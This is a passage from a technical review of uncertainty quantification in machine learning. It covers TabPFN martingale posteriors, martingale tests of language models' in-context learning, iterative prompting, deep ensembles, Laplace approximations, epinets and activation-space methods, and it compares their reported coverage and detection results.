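for d inputs. Flexible regression methods learn more slowly when there are more inputs, and this choice makes the intervals shrink more slowly too. With ten inputs, halving the width of an interval takes about 180 times as much data. With β = 1, the usual choice for simpler problems, it would take four times as much. Stopping the simulation early would also make the intervals too narrow, by almost 40% with 200 real rows, 1,000 simulated outcomes and ten inputs, so Nagler and Rügamer enlarge the steps to compensate.

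They tested the method on eight real datasets, using 20% of each for training. The true quantiles are unknown, so they substituted the predictions of a second network that received the other 80%. The method's 90% intervals for the 90th percentile contained this substitute in 89% of cases on average, ranging from 79% to 99% across datasets. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap, which gives the network resampled datasets, contained it in 72.5% of cases. Because the substitute comes from the same kind of network, the test cannot detect errors that both networks share. In simulations with a known truth, the method's coverage was also close to 90%, though it fell to about 80% in some settings with 50 observations.

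In this method, the network contributes only the starting forecast, and the update rule determines the rest from the numbers of rows and inputs. The method therefore does not recover the network's own epistemic uncertainty. Two networks with the same forecast would get the same interval, even if another observation would greatly change one network's forecast but not the other's. When Nagler and Rügamer used β = 1 instead, coverage fell severely, so the good results depend on a well-chosen formula as well as on the network.

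### TabMGP

*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN for all the updating. At each step, they draw an input at random from the rows so far, draw its outcome from TabPFN's forecast, and add the new row to the dataset. After 500 steps, they fit a linear or logistic regression to the combined real and simulated rows and record its coefficients. Repeating this many times gives a martingale posterior for the coefficients, even though TabPFN contains no such coefficients.

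They tested the method in 30 settings, 11 with synthetic data and 19 with real data, using 100 datasets in each. For real data, they treated the full dataset as the population and drew small samples from it. They checked how often a 95% region contained all the population's coefficients at once. The table shows average coverage within each group of settings.

| Type of data | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula updates | Bayesian model | Normal approximation |
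|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical outcomes, synthetic (7 settings) | 100% | 57% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Numerical outcomes, real (9) | 96% | 81% | 93% | 92% | 99% |
| Two classes, synthetic (4) | 84% | 85% | 100% | 56% | 98% |
| Two classes, real (8) | 97% | 97% | 100% | 87% | 99% |
| More than two classes, real (2) | 95% | 74% | Not available | 21% | 90% |

TabMGP came close to the target coverage on real data, often with smaller regions than the other methods that reached it. On the synthetic problems with numerical outcomes, its coverage was nearly 100%, so its regions were larger than necessary. Its coverage was as low as 78% on the synthetic problems with two classes. Ng and colleagues warn that the method's coverage can fall below the target in classification when there are few observations per coefficient, and that some simulations settle slowly.

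Their checks also suggested that TabPFN departs slightly from the martingale condition and a weaker version of it. They argue that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a simulation to settle, and they recommend checking directly whether the coefficients stop moving. The coverage results support using the method despite the departures, at least for coefficients that summarize a whole population. Those results do not test uncertainty about the outcome at a particular input, where an error in TabPFN's local updates could matter more.

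The method is slow. One draw takes about 70 seconds for classification and 200 seconds for numerical outcomes, although the draws can run in parallel.

### Reading the spread from past forecasts

Fortini and colleagues avoid simulation by looking at how the forecast changed as the network received the real data. They use the term Bayes-filtered transformer for any transformer trained on sequences from a prior in the way described above. Let gₖ be its forecast at some input after the first k rows. Their estimate of the posterior variance is

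(1/n²) Σ k² (gₖ − gₖ₋₁)², summed over k = 1, …, n

This works for the coin because, under Laplace's rule, the k-th toss changes the forecast by the prediction error divided by k + 2. Multiplying that change by k roughly recovers the error. The squared errors average about θ(1 − θ), so the formula gives about θ(1 − θ)/n, the usual variance of an estimated proportion.

With only ten tosses, the approximation is rough. If the coin lands heads, heads, tails three times and then heads, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.112, while the exact value is 0.131. If all seven heads come first, the formula gives 0.120, because its result depends on the order of the tosses even though the posterior does not.

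Under the general theorem, the posterior of the limiting forecast is approximately normal in large samples, with a variance given by this formula. The theorem still holds if the forecasts drift a little, provided the drifts cancel or fade quickly enough. The formula also requires the forecast's errors to shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n. Fortini and colleagues checked the conditions on two small networks trained on coin tosses and found no clear violation, although the network with less training showed some remaining drift. With 200 tosses, the normal approximation closely matched the exact posterior. They could not check the conditions on TabPFN because random error in the simulations would have hidden any drift.

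They did measure coverage for TabPFN, using problems with ten inputs and 50 datasets per setting. The table gives the coverage of 95% bands at individual inputs, with the average width in parentheses. The first two problems have normally distributed outcomes.

| Problem | Rows | Past forecasts | Bootstrap | Nagler and Rügamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 97% (0.39) | 93% (0.42) | 98% (0.85) |
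| Linear | 1,000 | 100% (0.25) | 91% (0.30) | 100% (0.55) |
| Dependent | 200 | 90% (0.38) | 94% (0.47) | 97% (0.89) |
| Dependent | 1,000 | 99% (0.29) | 92% (0.35) | 100% (0.50) |
| Poisson counts | 200 | 87% (0.07) | 90% (0.13) | 30% (0.10) |
| Poisson counts | 1,000 | 98% (0.10) | 85% (0.10) | 7% (0.00) |

With 1,000 rows, the bands from past forecasts reach the target and are mostly narrower than the alternatives. But they are wider than necessary on the first two problems. On the count data, they widen from 0.07 to 0.10 as the number of rows increases, although more data should reduce the uncertainty. With 200 rows of count data, bands meant to cover a whole set of inputs at once did so only 48% of the time. Nagler and Rügamer's method fails on counts, probably because their theory assumes a continuous outcome.

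### Low uncertainty far from the data

Fortini and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to be highest far from the observed inputs, and found this in a logistic regression example. They found the opposite on two toy classification problems, one with interlocking crescents and the other with three spirals. Far from the data, TabPFN gave all classes about the same probability, so its total uncertainty was high, but the method attributed nearly all of it to chance and little to epistemic uncertainty.

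A likely explanation is that the formula measures how much past observations moved the forecast at a given input. If none of them were nearby, the forecast there may hardly have moved. A forecast that has not moved for lack of relevant data then looks the same as one that has settled. In the extreme case of the all-or-nothing coin, the forecast has no history of changes before the first toss, yet that toss will move it all the way to 0 or 1.

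Fortini and colleagues suggest that the low values could help in searching for new molecules by keeping the search close to known compounds that are stable and safe. This may be a good reason to avoid distant inputs, but it does not show that the uncertainty there is due to chance. The low values could mislead someone choosing where to collect data into ignoring the regions where a new label would be most informative. One way to check would be to add a hypothetical label in such a region and see how much TabPFN's forecasts nearby change.

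### Exchangeable sequence models

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) explains why training on sequences can teach a network the right updates. By de Finetti's theorem, a network that predicts an infinite exchangeable sequence one observation at a time has an implicit prior. If we give the network some data and let it generate a long continuation, the continuation determines one draw from the posterior.

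This does not contradict the earlier result that a loss on single forecasts hardly rewards knowledge of one's ignorance. The probability of a sequence is the product of the successive forecasts, so the log losses of these forecasts add up to the log loss of the joint prediction:

−ln p(y₁, …, y_T) = −ln p(y₁) − ln p(y₂ | y₁) − … − ln p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The sure forecaster of a coin and the all-or-nothing forecaster make different forecasts after the first toss, so training at every sample size can distinguish them, while a test at one fixed sample size cannot. The training data must include many coins with several tosses each, so that the network can learn how much one toss of a coin reveals about the next.

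Ye and Namkoong tested the idea on linear regression with a known normal prior, where they could compute the exact posterior. They made the transformer less sensitive to the order of the data by removing its positional encodings and restricting which observations it could use for each forecast. They then used it to generate 200 more observations in each of 100 runs, fitted a regression to each run, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution of coefficients and the exact posterior.

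| Length of training sequences | 1 input | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.653 | 7.959 | 7.188 | 12.606 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 1.087 | 3.641 | 6.187 |
| 32 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 0.499 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.187 |

The network needed training sequences with considerably more observations than there were coefficients. With long enough sequences, it came close to the exact posterior and did far better than a GPT-2 language model with about 40 times as many parameters. These experiments used only synthetic data from the same family of problems as the training data.

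*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that a predictor can ignore the order of past draws and still generate a sequence that is not exchangeable. Suppose the predictor gives 1 a probability of 2/3 on each of the first two draws, whatever the first one was. On the third draw, it gives 0 a probability equal to the average of the first two draws, which does not depend on their order. But if the first draw is 1, the probability of 0 is 1/3 for the second draw and averages 5/6 for the third, which violates the martingale condition.

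The example applies to TabPFN, whose forecasts also don't depend on the order of the rows. In experiments with Gaussian process data, Mittal and colleagues found that a design unaffected by order had no advantage over an ordinary transformer in which information reaches each observation only from earlier ones. The ordinary transformer did about 10% better on sequences longer than those in training and generated long sequences faster.

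### One-step and multi-step inference

Mittal and colleagues distinguish one-step inference, in which the network predicts only the next outcome, from multi-step inference, in which it generates a series of future outcomes and adds each one to its input before generating the next. They prove that if the network is exactly right, the expected log-loss advantage of multi-step inference equals the sum of the mutual information between each new outcome and the earlier ones in the series. For normal data with unit variance and an unknown mean whose posterior variance is 0.1, the advantage is 3.6 nats over 100 outcomes.

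The difference also affects decisions. Suppose one option pays a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other always pays 0. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for the first option's average reward and chooses that option if the value is above 0. If we use a single imagined reward as the draw, it will fall below 0 about 16% of the time, even after we know the average exactly, so we will keep choosing the worse option in about 16% of rounds forever. Using the average of a long run of imagined rewards avoids this, because the noise cancels and only the uncertainty about the average remains. Mittal and colleagues prove that one-step inference can cause losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the losses of proper Thompson sampling grow only like the square root of that number.

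In a bandit experiment, an agent chose between two options with normally distributed rewards for 100 rounds. Multi-step inference reduced the reward lost by up to 60%, averaged over 1,000 random problems. In a second experiment, the agent chose which inputs to label in a regression problem where some inputs had more noise than others. One-step inference leads the agent to choose inputs with wide forecasts, even when the width comes only from noise. Multi-step inference reached the same predictive accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels.

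The networks in these experiments were trained on data from the same process that generated the test problems. The results therefore show how valuable the spread is when a network has learned the right updates, but not whether a general-purpose model has learned them.

### The martingale test of language models

Language models are also in-context predictors. If a prompt contains examples of a task, the model can often continue the pattern without further training, and several researchers have proposed that it does this by approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this proposal in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by checking whether the models' forecasts meet the martingale condition, which every Bayesian forecast of exchangeable data must satisfy.

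Falck and colleagues explain the test with a clinical trial of 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. A researcher could ask the model to predict patient 51 directly, or have it first generate outcomes for other missing patients, one after another, and then predict patient 51. The generated outcomes add no new information, so the second prediction should equal the first when averaged over many runs. Suppose the predicted chance of recovery instead starts at 60% for patient 51 and drifts steadily to 70% for patient 100. The generated patients would then recover about 65% of the time on average, and the treatment would look better than the model's first forecast implied. They call this kind of change "introspective hallucination".

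Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with simple synthetic data, so that they knew the true process and could compare the models with an exact Bayesian calculation. Over short generated sequences, the forecasts could satisfy the martingale condition, but the spread of the recovered parameter differed from the Bayesian reference. Over longer sequences, the forecasts drifted. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian inference predicts. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

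The drift makes a martingale posterior hard to interpret, because the posterior's center depends on how long the simulation runs. Passing the test does not make the posterior reliable either. The short sequences that passed had a stable average but the wrong spread, which the martingale condition does not determine.

### Iterative prompting

People usually ask a language model a question without giving it a dataset. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024 to measure epistemic uncertainty in this case. The model answers a question, then answers it again with its first answer included in the prompt. As in pair prediction, it is a sign of epistemic uncertainty if the second answer depends on the first.

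Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and after seeing one of them it repeats that answer with probability 0.9. The mutual information between the first and second answers is 0.37 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. If the model still gave each answer a probability of 0.5 after seeing the first, the mutual information would be zero, and the split would count as real variety among correct answers.

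Unlike pair prediction, iterative prompting does not train the model on independent responses, so the dependence can have other causes. The model might repeat an answer just because it appears in the prompt. For a question with many correct answers, such as "Name a city in France", this repetition would look like ignorance.

Asking the question many times in separate conversations does not solve the problem, because the answers are independent draws from the same forecast and show only that forecast, however many we collect. Many practical methods still work this way. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, and two methods based on agreement among sampled answers did best overall. Agreement can help identify answers that are likely to be wrong, but we cannot use it to tell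 whether disagreement comes from ignorance or from a question with several good answers. Ou and colleagues list the mutual-information method of Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues as a tool for ranking answers by uncertainty, which does not require the size of the estimate to be right.

### Asking the same question many times in sequence

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. In its method, prompted predictive resampling, a model writes a long list of answers to one question, each depending on the ones before it. Because each question has only a few possible answers, the researchers could read the exact probability of each answer from the model at every step.

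Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on 50 questions from three benchmarks. The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. They compare this drift to the early samples of a Markov chain simulation, which users normally discard, and regard the stable distribution as the model's true belief.

They reduced the drift in two ways. One was to start the list with a few seed answers, which the model had given when asked the question normally. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its first forecast matched its later ones. The table shows the accuracy and log loss of Llama-3.1-8B on each benchmark.

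| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 61.2%, 5.49 | 80.5%, 2.45 | 78.0%, 3.04 |
| Sequence of answers, no seeds | 46.0%, 1.25 | 62.6%, 1.12 | 50.0%, 1.52 |
| Sequence of answers, five seeds | 61.2%, 1.07 | 80.7%, 0.76 | 78.0%, 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 62.2%, 1.27 | 80.5%, 1.28 | 77.0%, 0.79 |

The stable distribution reached without seeds probably doesn't reflect the model's original forecast. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, so the sequence often settled on a different answer from the one the model gave when asked directly. Generating the list seems to have changed the forecast. Seed answers restored the accuracy by tying the sequence to the model's direct answers.

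The log loss improved greatly, mainly because the direct forecasts often gave wrong answers high probability. Results on other measures of calibration were mixed. With five seeds and no fine-tuning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.25 to 0.13 on TinyMMLU but widened from 0.11 to 0.20 on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the martingale condition does not guarantee calibration.

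All these scores also evaluate the average of the final distributions, which is a single forecast, so they do not test whether the spread between lists, which represents the epistemic uncertainty, is the right size. If a model strongly tends to repeat its answers, each list may settle on one answer and the spread will be large, whereas if it tends to vary them, the spread will be small. These tendencies need not be related to how much information the model has.

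Both sets of tests show that forecasts can drift when a language model generates its own data. The drift appeared in GPT-4, a leading model of its time, and in newer but much smaller models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, the two sets used different tasks. Neither paper tests the leading models of 2026, so we do not know whether those models drift less or have a more accurate spread.

### When to trust a simulated future

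A simulation is most trustworthy when the network was trained on many complete sequences from the kind of process it will face. The training loss then directly rewards correct updates, and the simulation approximates a posterior whose prior is the training distribution. Prior-data fitted networks and the models of Ye and Namkoong come closest to this. A language model learns mostly from text, where word order matters and long runs of independent answers to one question are rare. It may still have learned suitable updates for some tasks, but its training gives less reason to expect them.

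Small errors can accumulate even in the best case. Suppose a network's average excess log loss is 0.001 nats per forecast, which would be hard to notice on any benchmark. A TabMGP simulation has 500 steps, so the total is 0.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can differ for a given divergence, the probability of an event involving the whole sequence could be wrong by as much as 0.5. Actual errors may be much smaller, and the coverage of TabMGP suggests that they often are. But accurate single forecasts do not guarantee small errors over the whole sequence, and the risk is greater if the simulation produces sequences longer than those in training.

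A user can easily detect some failures without knowing the truth. If the average forecast changes during the simulation, or depends on the order of the data, the model's forecasts do not come from any single posterior. A simulation that passes both checks can still have the wrong spread. Detecting this requires data with known answers, such as synthetic problems of a similar size or small samples from a large dataset.

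Even a perfectly coherent simulation only shows what follows from the model's implicit prior. If TabPFN had learned its training distribution exactly, its simulated futures would give the correct posterior under a prior of random causal models and random networks. But a medical dataset may come from a process that is very improbable under this distribution. The intervals could then be much too narrow or too wide, even though they accurately represent the model's uncertainty.

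## Adding uncertainty to a trained network through its weights or activations

Simulating future data requires updating the predictor, either by refitting it or by adding rows to its input. Someone who downloads a trained image classifier may not be able to do either. Several methods therefore work from the trained network without simulating future data. Some estimate how much its weights could have differed, and others measure how unfamiliar a new input is.

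### Deep ensembles as the reference method

Researchers usually compare these methods with a deep ensemble. To build one, they train the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They average the members' predictions and treat the disagreement among members as epistemic uncertainty. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of members. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), in the original 2017 experiments, five members improved significantly on one network, while going beyond ten added little.

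Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, separate two sources of variation. A network's forecast would change if we collected a new dataset, and it would also change if we retrained on the old dataset from different starting weights. For an ensemble of m members, the variance of the average forecast is

(variance from the data) + (variance from training)/m

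Adding members reduces only the second term. Since all members share one dataset, their disagreement also reflects only the randomness of training. If we fit the coin's single parameter to 7 heads in 10 tosses from ten different starting values, every fit ends at 0.7, so the ensemble shows no disagreement even though the posterior standard deviation is 0.131.

Neural networks give different forecasts away from the training data because many settings of the weights fit that data about equally well. These differences are a useful sign that the data do not determine the forecast for some input, but their size need not match the width of a posterior. Huang and colleagues estimate the missing variance by training networks on separate batches of the data, which takes about as much computation as an ensemble.

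### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network, along with its training data and a prior for the weights. It treats the trained weights θ* as the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution around them:

p(θ | data) ≈ N(θ*, Λ⁻¹), with Λ = −∇² log p(θ* | data)

The matrix Λ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, including the prior's contribution. This extends the standard-error calculation to networks, so sharper curvature again means a smaller variance. We can draw several sets of weights from the normal distribution and compare their forecasts.

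If a network has d weights, Λ has d² entries. For a network with 25 million weights, about the size of the image classifier ResNet-50, storing Λ at four bytes per entry would take 2.5 petabytes, and inverting it would take on the order of 10²² operations. Practical versions keep only the diagonal or one block per layer, or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

A small example shows what the diagonal version can miss. Suppose the forecast is a·x₁ + b·x₂, the noise has variance 1, and both weights have standard normal priors. In all 100 training examples, x₁ and x₂ both equal 1, so the data constrain a + b tightly but give no information about a − b.

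| New input | Forecast depends on | Standard deviation, full matrix | Standard deviation, diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | a + b | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | a − b | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The diagonal version gives the same uncertainty for the familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its standard deviation for the unfamiliar input is ten times too small.

Even the full matrix describes the posterior only near one solution. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024) bounds the error of such normal approximations. The bound becomes small when the number of training examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights, which is about 2.2 billion for a digit classifier with 47,154 weights. The approximation may still work well with less data, but this theory does not guarantee it.

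### Scores from gradients

Wang and Ji propose a score that needs neither the training data nor any change to the network. They reason that if an input is unfamiliar, the network would need larger changes in its weights to represent it, so its output should be more sensitive to the weights. For each possible class c, they compute the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, and then combine the gradients:

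score(x) = Σ √p(c | x) ‖∇ log p(c | x)‖², summed over classes

The method gives later layers exponentially more weight because these layers combine features into a classification. It also averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. This produces one number per input, which can rank inputs by uncertainty but does not describe a distribution over the network's weights.

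The table shows how well the score separated familiar from unfamiliar images. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. "Entropy" refers to the entropy of the network's own forecast.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Entropy | Laplace approximation | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
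| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 88.9% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers | 53.4% | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 42.3% | 76.5% | 79.1% |

The results depended on how the layers were weighted. With CIFAR-100 and house numbers, giving the later layers more weight raised the AUROC from 81.4% to 87.3%. In another test, using only the last layer did worse than weighting all layers equally. When the score was used to choose training examples, networks averaged 48.8% accuracy over four datasets and ten rounds of labeling, against 46.0% with entropy and 44.1% with the Laplace approximation. The score was hardly better than entropy, however, at identifying the network's own errors on familiar images.

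The theoretical argument for the score is weaker than these results. Wang and Ji assume unlimited training data, so that the posterior shrinks to a point, and approximate it by a normal distribution with the same small variance σ² for every weight. But two distributions that shrink to a point can still differ in width by any factor, and σ does not come from the data. They also argue that gradients vanish for familiar inputs once training is complete. In the coin model, however, the slope of the log-probability is far from zero for both heads and tails, and only its average over the observed tosses is zero.

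For the fitted coin, the basic score is 7.8 if the weight is θ and 0.34 if it is the logarithm of the odds, even though both give the same forecasts. The score is also the same after 7 heads in 10 tosses as after 700 in 1,000. It therefore doesn't measure how uncertain the parameters are, though it can still be good at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Epinets

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a small network, called an epinet, to an existing one. The epinet takes features from the base network and a random index z, a list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outputs, before conversion to probabilities, add up as

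output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(features, z) + prior(features, z)

The prior part consists of random functions that stay fixed during training, like the prior functions in the Neural Testbed. The learned part trains on labeled examples with the ordinary log loss. It learns to cancel the random variation where there are data, so the forecast hardly changes with z there, but some of the variation remains elsewhere.

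To make a joint prediction, we use the same z for every input, multiply the resulting probabilities, and average over many values of z:

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)

Suppose a drawing could be a rabbit or a duck, and the forecast averaged over z is 0.5 for each. If the forecast is 0.5 for every z, two labels drawn independently with the same z agree with probability 0.5. If the forecast for "rabbit" is 0.9 for half the values of z and 0.1 for the rest, they agree with probability 0.82. The epinet can thus represent the difference between an ambiguous drawing and insufficient knowledge of it.

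The random functions determine how much uncertainty there is before training. Osband and colleagues prove that for linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior, a simple epinet recovers the exact posterior as the number of index dimensions grows. The proof requires that the random functions match the scale of the true prior and that noise of the right size is added to the training outcomes. There is no such guarantee for image classifiers.

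The main experiment added epinets to four sizes of ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The base weights stayed fixed, and the epinet trained for 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base network. The epinet made little difference to predictions of single labels, but it had a much lower log loss than an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50 networks when predicting ten labels jointly. The base network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. Even when predictions were averaged over 1,000 values of z, the epinet accounted for less than half the total computation.

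The test used dyadic sampling, so each batch of ten contained repeated copies of two images. Because a method could exploit the exact repetition, Osband and colleagues cropped and flipped each copy at random, and the epinet still did far better than the ensemble. But all copies kept the label of the original image, so this test, like the earlier ones, could not show how well a method handles ambiguous labels. On CIFAR-10H, where people disagreed about labels, an epinet's estimated variance was far too low.

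Results also depended on the scale of the random functions. On ImageNet, performance fell quickly when the scale was too large. On the Neural Testbed, a smaller scale improved single predictions, but joint predictions got worse if the scale was too small or too large. Tuning the scale on single labels could therefore make it too small for good joint predictions.

### Gaussian Process Activations

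Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) keep the weights fixed and add variance to the activations in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*. Their method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), needs the training inputs but not their labels. It runs the inputs through the network once and stores the values that reach the activation functions in chosen layers. These are fixed functions, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

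GAPA then replaces each activation function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The prior mean of the process is the original curve, and its observations are points on that curve. Since the observations match the prior mean exactly, the posterior mean is still the original curve and the network's point predictions do not change. The variance, however, depends on distance from the stored values. With a single stored value at distance r, it is

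c²(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))

This variance is zero at the stored value, 63% of its maximum at distance ℓ, and 98% at distance 2ℓ. GAPA sets the scales c and ℓ from simple statistics of the stored values. In practice, it compresses the stored values into clusters and uses the 50 nearest cluster centers for each new input. It then carries the variance through the remaining layers with approximate formulas, so one pass gives both a forecast and a variance.

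Bergna and colleagues compared GAPA with other methods on regression and on detecting unfamiliar images. The Laplace column shows the result of the best of several Laplace variants on each task.

| Task | Measure | Deep ensemble | Laplace | GAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delays | Log loss | 5.053 | 4.963 | 4.946 |
| Release years of songs | Log loss | 3.639 | 3.485 | 3.470 |
| Taxi trips | Log loss | 3.631 | 3.232 | 3.112 |
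| Trained on digits, tested on clothing | AUROC | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Trained on clothing, tested on digits | AUROC | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | AUROC | Not reported | 0.960 | 0.953 |

Lower log loss and higher AUROC are better. The digit and clothing results are for the faster of two versions of GAPA, and the CIFAR-10 results are for a network with 56 layers. On that network, GAPA took 3.3 seconds at test time, while the best Laplace variant took 364 seconds. But GAPA had a worse log loss on CIFAR-10 itself, 0.230 compared with 0.188 for that Laplace variant. In the regression tests, GAPA also included a learned estimate of the noise, so its low log loss there does not show that its epistemic variance was right.

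In a test on the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B, GAPA stored values from Wikipedia text and then had to distinguish other Wikipedia text from general web text. With at least about 1,000 cluster centers, it did better than the forecast's entropy could under any single rescaling of the outputs. Bergna and colleagues note that the language model was probably already familiar with the web text. GAPA's variance therefore measured distance from the stored text, which need not match what the model had learned.

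Distance also doesn't depend on how many outcomes the training data contains at each input. Every toss of one coin has the same input, so a new toss is at distance zero from the stored ones. GAPA would therefore give almost no epistemic uncertainty after ten tosses, or even one. Collecting a hundred new labels for every training image would narrow a posterior without changing the distances.

### What a larger network can replace

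Deep ensembles take a lot of computation, so it matters whether one larger network would do as well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 classifiers with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer, harder set of photographs. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images: their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

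The ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by the variance of their forecasts, summed over classes. For example, if two members give heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the ensemble forecasts 0.7. The members' average score is 0.26 if the coin lands heads and 1.06 if it lands tails, while the ensemble scores 0.18 and 0.98, which is 0.08 lower either way. The members' disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps, and in these experiments it also indicated where a larger network would help.

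Abe and colleagues conclude that a suitable single network can provide any significant benefit that ensembles offer for prediction or uncertainty. Their evidence supports this for single forecasts. But a larger single network still returns only one forecast per image, so users can't tell whether a 50% forecast comes from an ambiguous image or from the network's ignorance. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues found that as total size grew, single ResNets improved more than ensembles on single labels, but ensembles improved more on joint predictions. A larger network can therefore match an ensemble's accuracy without providing the information in the disagreement among the ensemble's members.

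That information is open to doubt because, although ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images, their members were also individually less certain there. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar data. In an example with exact Bayesian inference, however, the variance was still higher for unfamiliar inputs after the same kind of adjustment. They therefore warn against treating ensemble members as draws from a posterior.

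*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyzes networks with random hidden units in which only the last layer learns. It proves that if each network has more hidden units than there are training examples, and training does not penalize the weights, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance among the members' predictions is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite network's prediction and the infinite network's. This variance measures the effect of adding hidden units, and in general it is neither a posterior variance nor the variance over repeated datasets. Practical networks also train their hidden layers, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

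### Disagreement in very large models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that disagreement between ensemble members can collapse as models grow. The effect is easiest to see when the members are themselves ensembles. If individual forecasts have variance v, averages of M forecasts have variance v/M, so large sub-ensembles agree even where their members do not. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into sub-ensembles of increasing size, disagreement between the sub-ensembles shrank and became slightly less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

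In ensembles trained on handwritten digits, disagreement also fell as the networks became wider, even on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts and so acts like an ensemble itself. Selecting different parts of one wide network produced ten smaller networks that disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Detection of clothing improved slightly with width, so disagreement can shrink and still rank inputs well.

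Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied how disagreement changes with size in several families of language models. They split the loss of an average member as follows:

average member loss − lowest possible loss = spread + (ensemble loss − lowest possible loss)

The spread is the loss that the ensemble removes by averaging, so it measures disagreement among the members. The last term is the error that remains because the members share it, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call both parts epistemic, including error caused by models being too small. This definition is broader than uncertainty about the parameters of a given model.

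Both the disagreement between models and their shared error shrank as models grew, but the shared error shrank faster. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. Disagreement can therefore decline while making up a growing share of the remaining error. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the lowest possible loss. Most ensembles still predicted worse than a single larger model with the same budget, although the gap generally narrowed with size.

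More training data did not reduce disagreement in the same way. In small models that predict text one character at a time, disagreement changed little beyond 25 bytes of training text per parameter, even though uncertainty about parameters should keep shrinking as data accumulate. This is easier to explain if ensemble disagreement mainly reflects training randomness and model size, as the work of Huang and colleagues and Dern and colleagues suggests.

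The study also found that ensembles have less spread when their members share training to save compute. Members that shared the first half of their training and then continued separately had about 63% less spread than fully independent models. Members that shared one trained network and differed only in small added sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, had a quarter to half the spread of full networks that branched at the same point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues infer that methods that cover only the area around one trained solution, such as the Laplace approximation, may miss much of the variation between independent training runs.

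### What a frozen network leaves undetermined

These methods differ in how much of the original training data they use.

| Method | Original training data | Other source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Inputs and labels | Random starting weights and order of examples |
| Laplace approximation | Yes, to compute the curvature | Prior on the weights and a normal shape around one solution |
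| Gradient score | None | Assumed equal uncertainty in all weights |
| Epinet | Inputs and labels | Scale of the fixed random functions |
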